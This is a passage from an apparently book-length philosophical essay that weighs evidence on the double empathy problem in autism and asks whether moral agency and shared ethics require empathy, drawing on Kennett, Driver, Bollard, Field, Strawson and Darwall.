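In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton, Ropar and colleagues compared all three kinds of pair using a version of the party game Telephone. They divided 72 adults into nine chains of eight. Three chains were autistic, three were non-autistic, and three were mixed, with autistic and non-autistic people alternating. A researcher read the first person in each chain a story about a bear's surreal adventure, and each person retold it to the next. The researchers counted how many of the story's 30 details each person passed on.

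People in the non-autistic chains passed on an average of 12.4 details and those in the autistic chains 13.0, not a significant difference, but people in the mixed chains passed on only 8.9. Milton's thesis predicts this result, and the study became one of the main pieces of evidence for it. Participants also rated rapport, including comfort and enjoyment, lower in mixed chains than in non-autistic ones. There was moderate evidence that rapport was lower in mixed chains than in autistic ones when participants rated the person who had told them the story, but no evidence of this when they rated the person they had told it to.

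The result depends heavily on how the mixed chains began. In the study's regression, the first person in a mixed chain passed on about 5.5 fewer details than the first person in a non-autistic chain, but by the eighth person the gap was only about 1.5. These figures imply that mixed chains started with fewer details and then lost them more slowly, at about 1.6 per person compared with 2.15 in non-autistic chains, although the paper says that mixed chains lost details faster.

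The first person in each chain heard the story from a researcher, so a poor exchange with another participant cannot explain a low score in that position. In every mixed chain, the first person was non-autistic and was about to speak to an autistic listener. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these speakers may have been anxious or may have simplified the story to be helpful. But there were only three of these speakers, and they may just have remembered less of the story.

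The researchers tried to correct for this by scoring each person as a percentage of what the first person in the chain had passed on. The mixed chains still did worse, scoring 52 per cent compared with 59 for the non-autistic chains and 64 for the autistic ones, so bad luck at the start explains the gap less fully. But there were only three chains of each kind, and one forgetful person near the front can lower the score of everyone after them. The analysis treated the 72 scores as independent.

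*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 311 people in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas. The journal accepted the researchers' plan before they collected any data, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results. Each chain had six people, who passed on both a fictional story and a factual passage. Half of the mixed chains now began with an autistic person. The researchers told about two-thirds of the participants whether the others in their chain were autistic. Their statistical model accounted for the way each person's score depends on the people earlier in the chain.

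This time the mixed chains did about as well as the others. For the fictional story, the data were nearly 8 times as likely under a model that ignored the type of chain as under one that included it. For the factual passage, they were 125 times as likely. Autistic chains lost details of the fictional story slightly faster than non-autistic ones, but the researchers had not predicted this and reported it only for the story, so it may be due to chance.

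The larger study makes it much less likely that the 2020 result holds for mixed conversations in general. The penalty may have come from a few people in a few chains, or it may be real but limited to certain groups or settings. Crompton and colleagues point out that their second sample was more varied, and that its participants, who were about ten years younger on average, may have been more inclined to mask, or hide their autistic traits. The study did not measure masking.

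In both studies, autistic people passed information to each other about as well as non-autistic people did. This finding matters most for the dispute about where the difficulty lies, because it is hard to explain if autism by itself makes people poor at communicating. The best evidence for Milton's claim that a mismatch reduces how much information people exchange did not hold up. That doesn't support the older view, which also predicted that mixed chains would do worse.

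Rapport differed more between the types of chain. Participants gave five ratings of rapport, which were added into a score out of 500. Storytellers in non-autistic chains rated rapport about 36 points higher than those in mixed chains, and listeners about 22 points higher. But ratings in autistic chains were almost the same as in mixed ones. According to the paper's discussion, people preferred learning from someone of their own neurotype (autistic or non-autistic), but the ratings do not support this for autistic people. When the researchers had told participants who was autistic, listeners rated rapport about 20 points higher. Storytellers rated it about 18 points higher, though that difference was just short of statistical significance. Knowing who was autistic made little or no difference to how much of the story was passed on.

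Retelling a story is also an easy test of mutual understanding. The original story deliberately had no social content, and nobody had to work out what a hint meant or notice that a listener was upset. Both studies recruited people who could speak fluently and whose average IQ was high.

Jones, Botha and colleagues (2023), in *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem*, asked 102 non-autistic adults to judge conversations among 42 autistic and 44 non-autistic men. The observers rated the mixed conversations as the least successful. But they judged the autistic men more harshly than the men's own conversation partners had, and they underestimated how much the autistic men trusted those partners. Anyone settling a quarrel between an autistic and a non-autistic person should therefore be wary of relying on how the two seem.

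### Reading feelings

Passing on a story requires very little empathy, and psychologists usually study the two separately. They distinguish cognitive empathy, which is working out what another being thinks or feels, from affective empathy, which is responding emotionally to what it feels.

A 2025 meta-analysis of autism and empathy by Cusson, Meilleur, Bernhardt and Soulières, described in Autism Answers Back's *The Empathy Deficit Isn't Ours*, looked at cognitive and affective empathy separately. It is apparently the one that *What the World Got Wrong About Autistic People* says covered 226 studies and more than 57,000 participants. On average, autistic people had more difficulty with cognitive empathy than non-autistic people. The difference in affective empathy was smaller and, according to *The Autism and Empathy Myth*, was no longer significant when the researchers counted only the best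 studies. The largest differences came from questionnaires that give a single score for empathy. One of these, the popular Empathy Quotient, mixes questions about empathy with questions about social skills, so social awkwardness may look like a lack of empathy.

The results of individual experiments still conflict. *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* reports that 34 autistic people scored lower than 33 non-autistic people on both kinds of empathy. Participants read short descriptions of emotional situations, then rated how a friend or stranger would feel in them and how they themselves would feel imagining it. The study compared these ratings with average ones. This is a questionable way to measure empathy, because an autistic woman could lose marks for departing from the average even if she knew exactly how her autistic friends would feel.

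In *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, Rum, Feldman and colleagues (2026) used a better standard, people's own reports of what they felt. Five autistic and five non-autistic adults told true stories about their lives on video and rated their own emotions. Then 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic people each watched two of the stories, one from each group, and rated from moment to moment how positive or negative the storyteller felt. They also rated 12 specific emotions.

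The autistic viewers were as accurate as the non-autistic ones at telling what the storytellers felt, and neither group of storytellers was significantly harder to read. Autistic viewers may have done relatively better with autistic storytellers, but the effect was tiny (0.13 standard deviations) and not quite significant. The groups differed much more in how they rated their own empathy, with non-autistic viewers rating theirs 0.67 standard deviations higher.

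This conflicts with Cheang and colleagues' finding that viewers had more trouble with autistic narrators. Rum and colleagues used only five storytellers from each group, so one unusually open or guarded person could have noticeably changed the results. Their autistic volunteers may also not represent autistic people who need a lot of support. Even so, the study makes it hard to believe that either group is generally blind to the other's feelings.

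### Whether the thesis is clear enough to test

Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argue that researchers have never properly defined Milton's idea. They call it a striking example of a weak "derivation chain", the series of steps from a theory through definitions and measurements to predictions. They also say researchers commit the "jingle-jangle" fallacy, treating different things as the same because they share a name, or the same thing as different because it has two names. They advise clinicians and others not to base their practice on the idea until this improves.

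The experiments support the complaint that the name "double empathy" covers different things. Researchers have taken as evidence about it success or failure at remembering what happened to a bear, enjoying a stranger's company, and recognising sadness on a video. A person can manage one of these without the others.

Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that the older view, that autistic people lack empathy, is at least as vague. A review by Bollen found 31 conceptions of empathy in autism research. Many tests also rely on non-autistic signs of empathy, such as eye contact, and so may detect autism instead of a lack of empathy. They add that autistic people's own accounts are evidence, even if they can't be quantified, and that the older view has harmed autistic people. They think this harm is a good reason to prefer Milton's view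 if the two are equally shaky.

Bollen and van Grunsven are right to object to a double standard. But the vagueness of one theory does not make its rival clearer, and the harm a theory does is a reason to apply it carefully, not evidence that it is false. Their use of masking is also a problem. Some studies have found that autistic people have trouble empathising with each other, and Bollen and van Grunsven reply that these people grew up under non-autistic norms and may have been masking. Yet Crompton and colleagues suggest that masking may be why their mixed chains of autistic and non-autistic people did so well. If masking can explain both a bad conversation between two autistic people and a good one between an autistic and a non-autistic person, almost any result fits the thesis until somebody measures masking.

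A modest version of Milton's idea doesn't face this difficulty. The claim is only that misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people can come from either side, so nobody should assume in advance that the autistic person is at fault. The evidence supports this fairly well, but gives much less support to the bolder claim that people generally communicate better with their own kind.

### What each moral relation requires

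One-sided protection may require more accurate mind-reading than the stronger relations do, although only the protector has to do it. A woman who looks after a man with no speech has to work out whether he is in pain, and he cannot easily correct her if she is wrong. She may need to learn his movements as thoroughly as Terra has learned Bascom's. How much a protector has to know depends on what she owes. People who only have to leave a forest's bears alone can do so with very little idea of what the bears feel.

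Mutual forbearance requires each side to recognise what the other does, and it can last without much insight into why. The two fishing villages can illustrate this. Suppose they are equally strong, with the same payoffs as before, so that each has reason to keep the peace if it gives the next season at least half the weight of this one. In each season there is now a chance *e* that one village mistakes an accident, such as a net torn in a storm, for an attack, and starts a permanent feud. Real attacks never go unnoticed. Peace then survives into the next season with a probability of only 1 − *e*, so a village that gives the next season the weight *w* has reason to keep the peace if

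*w*(1 − *e*) ≥ 0.5.

If the villages make such a mistake one season in ten, the weight they must give to the future rises only from 0.5 to about 0.56. Their reasons to keep the peace hardly change, but the peace will last only ten seasons on average. If they agree to send a messenger before retaliating, and he clears up four out of five mistakes, the average rises to fifty seasons. This requires only that both sides understand and believe the messenger, not that they get better at guessing each other's motives.

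Mutual accountability depends much more on communication, but neither side has to understand immediately what the other meant. Beardon's two friends can ask each other, and the experiments give some reason to think that fluent autistic and non-autistic adults can communicate quite complicated information to one another.

People also need words for their complaints. Hacking thought that ordinary language, which non-autistic people made to describe their own experience, has few ready-made words for autistic experience, and that autistic writers are now creating some. One of his examples is sensitivity to light, which some researchers call "acuity". That word sounds neutral or even enviable, but many autistic people find too much light unbearable. They often borrow the word "pain", although it doesn't quite fit either. When an office worker complains about the lights, her manager may understand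 the sentence but not recognise it as a complaint, and reply that she is lucky to have such sharp eyes. Dinishak considers it an injustice to neglect autistic people's own words, partly because this makes their experience harder to understand, even for themselves.

A complaint or an apology also has to be believed, and the lower rapport in mixed pairs may matter more for this than the details they pass on. *First Impressions Towards Autistic People* (2025) describes growing evidence that observers form less favourable first impressions of autistic people than of others. Someone who hears a flat voice as insincere may understand every word of an apology and still reject it. Friends can overcome this because each has time to learn how the other's words relate to his actions. The farmer could likewise judge the lion's apology by whether the lion left the other goats alone.

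## Whether moral agency requires empathy

A lion might leave goats alone because it cares about them, because it thinks killing them would be wrong even though it feels nothing for them, or because it fears the farmer's gun. A lion moved only by fear is acting prudently rather than morally. Philosophers disagree about the lion that thinks killing goats is wrong but feels nothing for them, because many follow Hume in holding that morality begins with feeling what others feel, which he called sympathy and most philosophers now call empathy.

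The golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would want others to treat them, seems to need empathy too. The man who told his friend that she looked fat and haggard treated her as he would have been content for her to treat him. To apply the rule well, he would have had to imagine how the remark would feel to someone unlike himself. Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith (2008), in *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, start from this rule and ask why autistic people have a sense of morality if they find such imagining difficult. Driver (2010), in *Caring and Empathy*, sets out the four claims that make up their puzzle:

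1. Empathy is the only source of morality.
2. People who have no empathy should have no morality.
3. Autistic people lack empathy.
4. Autistic people have a sense of morality.

The last three claims cannot all be true. If people without empathy have no morality, and autistic people have no empathy, then autistic people have no morality, which the last claim denies. The first claim is the usual reason for believing the second, but there could be other reasons. For example, empathy might be one of several things that morality needs. Denying only that empathy is the sole source of morality therefore doesn't resolve the contradiction. The contradiction disappears if autistic people merely have less empathy than others, because the second claim is about people who have none.

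### Kennett's comparison with psychopaths

One influential answer comes from Kennett (2002), whose *Autism, empathy and moral agency* starts from psychopaths, who know the moral rules but do not care about them. Clinicians diagnose psychopathy with a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare, which covers emotional traits, such as glibness, grandiosity and a lack of remorse, and behaviour, such as impulsiveness and crime from an early age. Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, retells a typical case from the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley. When a mother who was ill and visibly in pain asked her 17-year-old son to fetch some things from the shops, he refused with an indifference that shocked her.

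Many people would say that the boy lacked empathy. Kennett points out that, according to the psychology of the time, autistic people lacked empathy as well, yet many of them had a strong sense of duty. She concludes that a lack of empathy can't be what makes psychopaths amoral. She argues that they lack "reverence for reason", Kant's respect for the moral law, which autistic people have. A person with this reverence treats other people's interests as reasons for action, just like his own, even if he has great trouble finding out what those interests are.

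Kennett's examples come from autistic people's descriptions of their lives. Jim Sinclair once met a man who was sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the man was upset and that there was something he could do that would be better than nothing, but not what it was. He worked out that he should touch him. Temple Grandin describes a library of videotapes in her mind of how people have behaved in different situations, which she plays back to predict what someone will do next. Kennett calls this method "cold" because it relies on the intellect and hardly at all on feeling.

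Kennett therefore denies that empathy is the only source of morality and that people without it must be amoral. She thinks empathy is mainly a way to find out what matters to others, and that people who find it difficult can instead ask questions, study past cases or rely on what others tell them.

The comparison with psychopaths is weaker evidence than it seems, because either empathy or reverence for reason may be enough to make someone a moral agent. Psychopaths would then be amoral because they lack both, and their lack of empathy would be part of the explanation. Kennett would still be right that empathy isn't necessary, but all the evidence for this would come from the cases of autistic people, and it would count only if those people really lacked empathy and acted from duty.

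Michael Slote, who builds his ethics on empathic caring, doubts that autistic people both lack empathy and have a sense of morality. As Driver reports his reply, some may have empathy, since many autistic people feel close to animals, while the people in Kennett's examples seem to want to please others or fit in more than to do what is right. Slote denies one claim or the other, depending on the facts. This makes it hard to see how any autistic person could count against his theory, because on his view anyone who acts well either has empathy or isn't really acting morally. Many non-autistic people also behave well because they want to fit in.

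### Emotions other than empathy

Victoria McGeer agrees with Kennett that morality does not depend on empathy alone, but she thinks it still depends on emotion. According to Hens's summary in *Cognitive Explanations of Autism*, McGeer's *Varieties of Moral Agency* (2008) draws on their autobiographies to argue that autistic people often find it hard to predict what others will do, which makes them anxious. They come to want order and structure, often passionately, and use reason to find rules that provide them. This is close to Hume's view that reason serves the passions, except that the passion here is for order.

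According to Driver, McGeer suggests that moral life involves several kinds of concern: compassion for others, concern for one's place in the social order, and concern for cosmic order and one's place in it. If so, two people could be equally moral while drawing on these concerns in very different proportions. Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024) provide some evidence of such a difference. They studied 62 people in person and 443 online, and found that autistic adults supported "binding" values, such as loyalty to one's group, less than non-autistic adults did. When they read short scenarios, the autistic adults also reported less envy and less pleasure at other people's misfortunes.

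These are only self-reports, but they suggest that concern for social position plays a smaller part in autistic people's morality. They also count against Slote's idea that autistic people behave well to fit in. This doesn't mean autistic people are less moral, since loyalty to a group leads people to do wrong as well as right.

However, a passion for order is not obviously a moral motive, since even a caste system is orderly. McGeer worried that some of what looks like morality in autistic people may be a need to follow whatever rules they have learned, without understanding what the rules are for. If so, they should treat all rules alike. But *Moral Appraisal for Everyone* (Field 2021) cites 1996 research by James Blair showing that autistic people can typically distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. For example, wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the school allowed it,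 but hitting a classmate would still be wrong. Someone who cared only about order would have no reason to make that distinction.

Jefferson and Sifferd (2023), in *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience*, also reject McGeer's worry. They think autistic people who stick to a rule are often just being more consistent than everyone else. For example, a non-autistic person who believes that flying harms the climate may still think it is all right to fly the family somewhere for a big birthday. An autistic person may not see why a birthday makes any difference, and it is hard to explain why it should.

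Driver defends Hume differently, by separating four things that people call empathy. A person can imagine herself in someone else's position, catch his feelings, feel what seems appropriate to his situation, or feel sorry for him. Successful swindlers are good at the first. Catching feelings can get in the way, since a doctor who has to decide which casualties to treat first would be useless if she felt all their distress. Driver thinks morality requires, more than any of these, caring about others and being able to reflect on that caring, to endorse or correct it. Like Hume, she thinks animals can care but cannot reflect in this way. Autistic people can do both, and their difficulty is getting the information they need.

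So Driver, like McGeer, gives up the claim that empathy is the only source of morality but keeps the idea that morality rests on what people care about. This seems the most plausible reply to Kennett, though it makes the disagreement between Driver and Kennett look smaller. Kennett says autistic people recognise others' interests as reasons, while Driver says they care about those interests. It is not clear that any different response by Sinclair to the sobbing man would have shown which of them was right.

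### Whether autistic people lack the relevant empathy

Bollard agrees with Kennett that autistic people can be moral agents, but denies that they lack empathy in the way psychopaths do. Her argument depends on the distinction between cognitive and affective empathy. Kennett treats affective empathy as a result of cognitive empathy, so that anyone bad at working out what others feel would also fail to respond to those feelings.

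Two experiments that Bollard describes suggest that autistic people may have trouble recognizing other people's feelings but respond emotionally once they know about them. Marian Sigman and colleagues had parents pretend to hurt themselves with a toy hammer while playing with their children. The autistic children were less likely to notice, but when the distress was obvious enough for them to notice, they responded with feeling as often as the other children and went on to offer comfort. Isabel Dziobek and colleagues showed people photographs and asked what each person was feeling. Autistic participants did worse, but once the researchers told them the answer, they reacted as emotionally as the other participants.

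Psychopaths show the opposite pattern. In one study, 25 psychopaths did as well as 25 other people at working out what characters in a story were thinking. But other experiments found that psychopaths have unusually weak physical reactions to signs of distress. Bollard concludes that a lack of affective empathy may after all explain why psychopaths are amoral, since autistic people don't lack it.

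She draws partly on Timothy Krahn and Andrew Fenton, who in 2009 questioned the supposed deficit. Krahn and Fenton argued that if autistic people can respond with empathy, they have what the theory requires of a moral agent. If they cannot, and still sometimes act morally, then the theory is probably wrong. Either way, nobody could use the theory to deny that autistic people are moral agents. More recent research has mostly supported the first possibility, finding little or no average difference in affective empathy between autistic and non-autistic people.

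Bollard also doubts that Kennett's examples show reverence for reason. Sinclair may have touched the sobbing man because he thought it was right, because it is what people normally do, or because he felt for the man and wanted to comfort him. Only the first motive would make this an act from duty in Kant's sense. The doubt is fair, but it applies to everyone. Dineen (2018) points out in *Kant, emotion and autism* that Kant thought people could be mistaken even about their own motives.

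Bollard argues that a Kantian agent may need affective empathy too. Kant thought people had an indirect duty to cultivate compassionate feelings, and should visit sickrooms and debtors' prisons instead of avoiding them to spare themselves pain. According to the Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman, people test a plan against the moral law only when they notice that the situation raises a moral question. Even a man who acts on principle will never ask whether he may ignore his neighbour's pain if he never notices it. Bollard proposes that affective empathy is one of the ways people notice such questions.

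But in the experiments she describes, the autistic participants first noticed the answer or heard it from someone else, and the feeling came afterwards. Psychopaths do not seem to lack information either. A man who threatens people for money knows that they are frightened, but he has no sense that their fear counts against what he is doing. Affective empathy may be how most people acquire that sense. Kennett could accept this and reply that by reverence for reason she means having that sense, however a person acquires it. Bollard's argument doesn't show that nobody could acquire it without feeling.

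Dineen defends Kennett's conclusion while accepting most of Bollard's evidence. She imagines Anne, an autistic girl who is afraid of music and dancing. On the morning of a class party, Anne breaks the CD. She may feel sorry for her classmates, who are very upset, but she can't understand why anyone would want a disco and doesn't know how to make things better. Dineen cites a study by Amie Senland and Ann Higgins-D'Alessandro in which autistic adolescents said they felt compassion but could not always use it to decide what to do, and were more distressed than other adolescents. She argues that feeling therefore does not guide autistic adolescents, and that a theory that makes the right feelings part of virtue sets them up to fail.

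Anne's case shows that compassion isn't enough to guide someone who doesn't know what others want, but it may still be necessary. If Anne felt nothing for her classmates, she might not want to learn what had upset them.

### Studies of moral judgement and conduct

Psychologists have studied autistic people's morality more directly, though mostly with people they called "high-functioning". Jefferson and Sifferd review several of these studies. In 2006 Alan Leslie and colleagues found no significant differences between the moral judgements of autistic and non-autistic children. They concluded that moral judgement can develop, to some degree, independently of the ability to work out what other people think. The result counts against the view that telling right from wrong requires an ordinary level of this ability. But failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one, and the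 result has no bearing on what motivates the children.

Autistic people did differ from others when Moran and colleagues (2011) asked about intentions. Suppose one cook serves mushrooms that she has every reason to think are safe, and her guest falls ill. Another cook tries to poison her guest, but the mushrooms turn out to be harmless. Most people judge the second cook more harshly. According to Felletti, in *What Autism Can Tell Us*, Moran and colleagues found that autistic people did not judge attempted harms differently from accidental ones. Felletti suggests that the reason may be difficulty in taking other people's perspectives.

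If this finding is right, cognitive empathy affects how people assign blame more than it affects which rules they accept. Jefferson and Sifferd report that autistic and non-autistic people otherwise make roughly the same judgements about which actions are wrong. Both groups would agree that nobody should poison a guest, but they might disagree about how much blame the first cook deserves. Two kinds of beings could have such disagreements and still share most of an ethics.

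Dineen describes a study by Li and colleagues (2014) in which autistic and non-autistic children first judged whether characters in a story were naughty or nice, and then played repeated games with them. Both groups judged the characters correctly, and the autistic children judged harming others more harshly. In the games, the non-autistic children cooperated more with nice partners than with naughty ones, while the autistic children treated both alike, though the two groups were equally cooperative overall.

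The researchers thought that the autistic children might consider a partner's character less. Dineen adds that the children may have been following a strict rule to treat everyone fairly. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither shows a lack of moral concern. A child who ignores a partner's record may be fairer than other children but also easier to exploit.

Other research covers conduct outside the laboratory. Jefferson and Sifferd cite Dempsey and colleagues (2020) as finding that autistic people are generally moral and follow rules, and King and Murphy (2014) as finding that they are not over-represented in crime statistics. These results count against the prejudice that people who struggle to read others must be dangerous. They are much weaker evidence about moral agency, because a person can obey the law out of fear or habit, and most wrongs, such as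 letting down a friend, never reach a court.

Brewer, Marsh and colleagues ran the study most relevant to Kennett's view. They asked autistic and non-autistic people how morally acceptable it would be to say various things likely to arouse emotion, and which emotion each statement would evoke. Some participants in both groups had alexithymia, difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions. Alexithymia predicted the moral judgements of the non-autistic participants, as one would expect if they were consulting their feelings, but not those of the autistic participants. This suggests that autistic people may base such judgements on something other than emotion, perhaps on rules. But a person can judge by rules and still care about others, so the study doesn't show that autistic people are moral without affective empathy.

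Felletti concludes that research on autism cannot settle what affective empathy contributes to moral reasoning. This seems right, and it undermines Kennett's use of autism as much as Slote's. If most autistic people have affective empathy, their moral agency can't show that morality is possible without it. A better test would be people who respond very little to others' feelings but still try hard to treat them well. Autism does show that a person can be a conscientious moral agent while finding it unusually difficult to work out what others think and feel.

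### Barnbaum's conclusion and the argument in reverse

Deborah Barnbaum used the same difficulty to reach a much harsher conclusion. Her book *The Ethics of Autism: Among Them, but Not of Them* (2008) starts from the theory that autistic people have a deficient "theory of mind", or ability to work out what others think. The best-known test of this ability uses two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for it. Most children correctly say "the basket" from about the age of four, but autistic children tend to give this answer later.

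Hens excuses Barnbaum for accepting a theory that most people accepted at the time. She is less forgiving of Barnbaum's conclusions that autistic people live among others without truly belonging, and that parents may therefore use reproductive technology to avoid having an autistic child. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) describes the book more severely. According to the essay, Barnbaum denies that autistic people have any moral capacity, excludes them from the moral community, and argues that all autistic foetuses should be aborted.

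On either account, Barnbaum's argument has at least two problems. First, failing the test does not show a permanent lack of moral agency. Many autistic children pass it a few years late, and nobody thinks that a non-autistic three-year-old who fails it will never be a moral agent. Hens also mentions the autistic writer Nick Pentzell, who thinks that children may fail because they are too overloaded by sights and sounds to think about Sally's marble. Second, even if the test did show this, it would not follow that anyone was outside the moral community. A newborn is not a moral agent, but others certainly have duties to her.

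Hens concludes more broadly that theories about what autism is can settle ethical questions before anyone has discussed them. She thinks philosophers should study the experiences of many different autistic people before drawing conclusions about morality. In a study of autistic life writing, Stenning similarly questions the assumption that there is a standard psychological make-up, both common and morally valuable, that autistic people fall short of.

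The Critical Neurodiversity essay applies Barnbaum's argument to non-autistic people. If moral agency requires empathy, and people with little insight into others are therefore less than full moral agents, then non-autistic people are also less than full moral agents, at least towards autistic people, whom they often misread. The essay calls this a "double moral agency problem", after Milton's double empathy problem. It adds that non-autistic people are probably more impaired, because society gives them little reason to think about autistic people's needs. One of its examples is the sympathy that parents often receive after killing an autistic child.

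The essay describes what would follow if moral agency required empathy, but does not claim to have shown that it does. So far, the argument only extends the requirement to everyone. This does not refute it, because someone who accepted the requirement could agree that each group has limited agency towards the other.

But that position is very hard to accept. Jefferson and Sifferd give the example of a German who misses the criticism in a polite British remark. She doesn't become less of a moral agent when she lands in London, because her conscience hasn't changed and she only lacks information. The position has worse consequences in the case of discrimination. If an employer who misunderstood his autistic staff were not fully an agent in his dealings with them, he would not be fully to blame for treating them badly, and the essay clearly implies that people like him are to blame. A reader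 makes a related point in a comment below the essay, that people often fail to empathize because they don't try.

So the reversed argument works best as a reason to reject the requirement, at least for cognitive empathy. Someone who misunderstands other people knows less about them, but he can still act on moral reasons, including the reason to find out more before he acts. The argument depends only on the modest version of Milton's thesis, that either group may misread the other.

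### Whether different motives can support one ethics

If empathy is only one route to moral concern, beings who share an ethics may keep its rules for quite different reasons. Philosophers distinguish caring about the things that make actions right or wrong, such as pain, fairness or honesty (caring *de re*), from caring about doing what is right, whatever that turns out to be (caring *de dicto*). Nomy Arpaly and Elizabeth Harman think that only caring *de re* matters to whether someone deserves praise or blame.

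Field argues that Arpaly and Harman's view is unfair to some people. She imagines Mike, an autistic man who wants others to be well and believes that knowing the truth is always good for them. He finds it hard to predict when the truth will hurt. When his family explain why someone is upset, he finds the explanation a little far-fetched and struggles to believe that hurt feelings could matter so much. On Arpaly and Harman's view, Mike is to blame whenever he hurts someone by telling the truth, because he isn't responding to something that makes his remark wrong.

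Field compares Mike to herself as a cook. She can't taste any difference when someone salts the pasta water, but she accepts that there is probably a reason for it, so she follows the recipe when she has guests. Mike can likewise ask someone he trusts whether a remark would be wrong and, if so, keep quiet for that reason. If the advice turns out to be bad, Field thinks he does not deserve blame, since he was trying to do right by the best means he had. She holds that people deserve praise or blame according to whether they respond to the moral reasons one can reasonably expect them to recognise. One can expect Mike to care that an act is wrong even when he can't see why.

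She contrasts Mike with Scrooge, who improves his workers' conditions because ethicists have told him it is right and he expects a good reputation to increase his profits. Scrooge could care about his workers but doesn't bother to. He also cares about rightness only as a means to profit.

Mike is an invented character, and the evidence suggests that many autistic people are not much like him. The man who told his friend that she looked haggard was already concerned for her. If he now follows a rule against commenting on people's looks, he can do so because he doesn't want to hurt her, even if her reaction still puzzles him, so the rule need not be a substitute for concern.

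Some philosophers find Mike's motive unattractive. Michael Smith argued that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their children and friends, not just about doing what they believe is right. Most people would rather a friend visited them in hospital because he missed them than because he had concluded that he ought to. But this seems to be more about friendship than about sharing an ethics. A neighbour who returns a lost wallet only because keeping it would be wrong has treated its owner perfectly well.

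People with these two motives can also correct each other. Those who act from feeling tend to make exceptions for people they like, and someone who cares about applying the rule consistently may object. When people who rely on a rule apply it in a situation it doesn't suit, someone who notices the harm can tell them. For this to work, each side has to take the other's objections seriously. Mike, for example, may sometimes be right that a painful truth is worth telling. If non-autistic people always gave the advice and autistic people always took it, the ethics would belong only to the non-autistic people.

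But caring about rightness as such isn't enough for two beings to share an ethics. The bee who kills her brother may care about her duty as much as Mike cares about his. Mike can share an ethics with his family because they already agree about most of what is right, and because he trusts them about the rest. The human visitor to the hive has neither that agreement nor that trust, so the bee's conscientiousness would only make her harder to dissuade.

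Not everyone could have this motive, either. Another of Field's characters, Bonnie, is a psychopath who takes the first taxi in the rain although a pregnant woman behind her urgently needs to get to hospital. Bonnie has memorized lists of forbidden acts, but this one was not on any of them, and Field excuses her. Field would not excuse her for murdering the woman out of boredom while waiting. Bonnie knows that most people think murder is very wrong, and Field argues that she should see the risk that they are right. But seeing that risk gives Bonnie a reason to hold back only if she cares at least a little about avoiding what is wrong. If she doesn't, only the fear of being caught can restrain her, and her relation to other people is at best one of mutual forbearance.

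A lion that felt nothing for goats but cared about not doing wrong would be in a better position than Bonnie. The farmer could explain to it which animals it must not kill, and it would have a reason to listen. She might even prefer it to a lion that was fond of her goats but made exceptions when it was very hungry. But she would have to tell the unfeeling lion when she bought sheep, because it wouldn't spare them out of empathy.

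## Holding each other to account across differences

The farmer could deal with the unfeeling lion by studying its habits, building a higher fence and leaving meat at the far end of the pasture. Or she could tell it that it had no right to eat her goat. Either approach might save the next goat, but she is asking the lion to answer for what it did only in the second case.

Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, drew a similar contrast between two ways of dealing with human beings. A man who treads on a woman's hand may hurt her just as much by accident as out of contempt, but she will resent the contempt in a way she wouldn't resent the accident. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the good or ill will that others show us. People also feel indignant on behalf of others and guilty about their own conduct.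 Strawson thought all these attitudes reflect a demand for some degree of goodwill.

If the woman learns that somebody pushed the man, she excuses him. She still expects goodwill from him, and finds that he never failed to show it. If she learns that he lives in a world of delusions, she exempts him and stops demanding goodwill from him. She takes what Strawson called the objective attitude, and sees him as someone to manage, treat or avoid. She can still fear or pity him, or even feel some kinds of love for him, but she cannot resent him. As Strawson wrote, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

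This attitude rules out mutual accountability because people who take it use complaints only to manage someone's behaviour. Suppose a nurse tells a deluded patient that he has been unkind, but only because those words usually quieten him. If he replies that she was unkind first, she records his reply as a symptom. She doesn't blame him, but he can't hold her to account either. Strawson says that to the extent people see someone this way, they do not see him as a member of the moral community. He seems to mean the community of responsible agents, since the nurse still has duties to her patient.

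Strawson noticed that people can take the objective attitude to ordinary adults too, for instance as a refuge from the strains of involvement. This is tempting for people who often misunderstand each other. A woman who is tired of arguing with an autistic colleague may stop objecting to anything he does and quietly arrange the work around him. A patient colleague would instead ask him what he meant, and might still complain once she knew. If everyone works around him, he won't learn when he has annoyed someone or get a chance to say what annoys him.

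### What a demand assumes

Stephen Darwall has examined what people assume when they make a moral demand. Suppose a man is standing on a woman's foot. She might point out that he is causing pain, which gives anyone who can help a reason to do so. He could accept that reason without thinking that she had any authority over him. If she instead demands that he get off, he can accept her demand as valid only if he also accepts that she is entitled to make it and will have grounds for complaint if he stays. According to Darwall, in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, the man is then answerable to her and must at least consider what she asks.

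People therefore assume more about the other party when they make a moral demand than when they make a threat. If the man moves because he is afraid that she will hit him, he has obeyed her without accepting her authority. Threats are also enough to make the two fishing villages leave each other's nets alone. Someone who makes a moral demand assumes that the other can recognise her authority, act on it freely and blame himself if he doesn't, so it would be pointless to make one of a raccoon.

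Darwall goes much further. He thinks that being under a moral obligation is the same as being accountable to someone, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint*. He also argues that anyone who makes a demand of another person is thereby committed to mutual accountability. If the bee demands that the human visitor step away from her hive, she would owe him an answer when he asks why she is killing her brother. She could avoid this only by admitting that her demand was a threat.

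Metapsychology's *The Second-Person Standpoint* questions whether Darwall's argument works, even if people do presuppose what he says they do. The doubt seems justified, because people presuppose many things that are false. A driver who shouts at his car for not starting treats it as something that could have tried harder, but this doesn't make the car answerable to him. The objection leaves intact Darwall's narrower point that, whatever makes moral demands valid, they can only work as demands on beings able to accept them.

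### One complaint from start to finish

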